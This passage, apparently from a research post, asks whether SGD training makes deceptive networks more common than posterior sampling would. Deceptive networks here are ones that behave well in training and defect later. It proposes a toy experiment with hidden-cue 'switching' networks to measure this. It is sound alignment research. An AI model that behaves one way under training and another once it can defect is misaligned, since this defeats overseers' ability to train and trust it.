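This probably does not apply to strategic deception. A deceptive network's goal and planning would produce its good behaviour during training, so weight decay would not particularly tend to remove them. It could remove details of what the network would do once it had the chance to defect, but only if training never used the weights involved.

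SGD also tends to reach a lower loss than individual posterior samples do, so it should be more sensitive to any increase in loss caused by deception. If a deceptive network's extra reasoning uses capacity that would otherwise improve performance, further training could favour an honest network that does the task more directly. But training could favour a deceptive network if Xu and Hubinger are right that deception lets a network use everything it knows about the training objective before its own goal matches that objective.

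The path that training takes could also make deceptive networks more or less common. Grokking shows that training can reach a solution with less volume first and stay there for a long time. If small improvements lead from a crude goal to deception sooner than to honesty, SGD could produce deceptive networks more often than their volume suggests. If early training builds simple habits that already perform well, it might never reach the planning that deception requires. Xu and Hubinger's account of the path is plausible, but it assumes that a network has a goal which training can improve separately from what the network knows. Belrose and Pope reject that assumption and expect networks to learn collections of habits that apply in particular contexts.

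In small regression networks, training also produced a narrower range of functions than posterior sampling did. This narrowing could make either deceptive or honest networks rarer, depending on which kind is already the minority in the posterior. Similarly, making the posterior colder can favour first one solution and then the other, as in the example of two basins.

On balance, the evidence suggests that SGD is less likely than posterior sampling to leave random behaviour in parts of a network that are not used on the training data. It is unknown whether SGD is more or less likely than posterior sampling to produce a network that deceives as a deliberate strategy. Experiments commonly find that SGD generalises better than random sampling on small tasks, but this is only weak evidence that SGD favours honest networks, because a deceptive network could also do very well on the test images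 in those experiments.

### An experiment that would measure it

One could measure the distortion directly in a network small enough for guess and check, such as the seven-input network from the first counting experiments. Six inputs would describe the task, and the seventh would be a cue. The training set would contain all 64 combinations with the cue off, labelled by a simple rule. The 64 combinations with the cue on would be reserved for testing.

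Two kinds of network would be of interest. A "keeping" network follows the rule on at least 90 per cent of the inputs with the cue on, and a "switching" network gives the opposite answer on at least 90 per cent of them. They behave identically in training. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Draw random weights and keep every network that fits the 64 training examples. If one in 100,000 does, a billion draws yield about 10,000 exact posterior samples.
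2. Train 10,000 networks on the same examples, with starting weights from the same distribution.
3. Count the keeping and switching networks in both groups.
4. Divide the odds of switching after training by the odds of switching in the posterior. The result is c(switching)/c(keeping).

Suppose both groups contained 9,000 keeping networks, but the posterior samples included 100 switching networks and the trained ones included 300. The estimated distortion would be 3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 3.8. As a check, the same comparison between two random halves of the posterior samples should give a ratio close to 1.

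The next step would be to vary the training procedure while keeping the posterior fixed. Weight decay should make switching rarer, since it would shrink the unused weights attached to the cue. Without weight decay, those weights would have the same distribution as in the posterior, so if the distortion remained large, something else about training would have to be causing it. Training for longer after the first perfect fit would show whether the distortion shrinks with time.

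A cue that never appears in training is a poor imitation of deception, because training doesn't lead the network to develop any mechanism that responds to it. A second version could use two cues that never appear together during training. Either cue alone would reverse the correct answer, so the network would have to learn to switch. Researchers could then test which of several possible rules the network follows when both cues are present. This would measure which way SGD tends to extend a mechanism that the network learned in training.

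Repeating the experiment with more inputs and wider networks would be the most informative part. Guess and check would soon become too slow, but the Wang–Landau algorithm or carefully checked HMC could replace it for moderately larger networks. If the distortion stayed below a factor of ten as networks grew, posterior odds of a billion to one would be a fairly reliable guide to this kind of hidden behaviour. If it grew by several orders of magnitude with each increase in size, volume would be a poor basis for predicting either deception or honesty in large networks. The switching networks would not plan or have goals, so even with a precise result we would not know how SGD treats networks that do.
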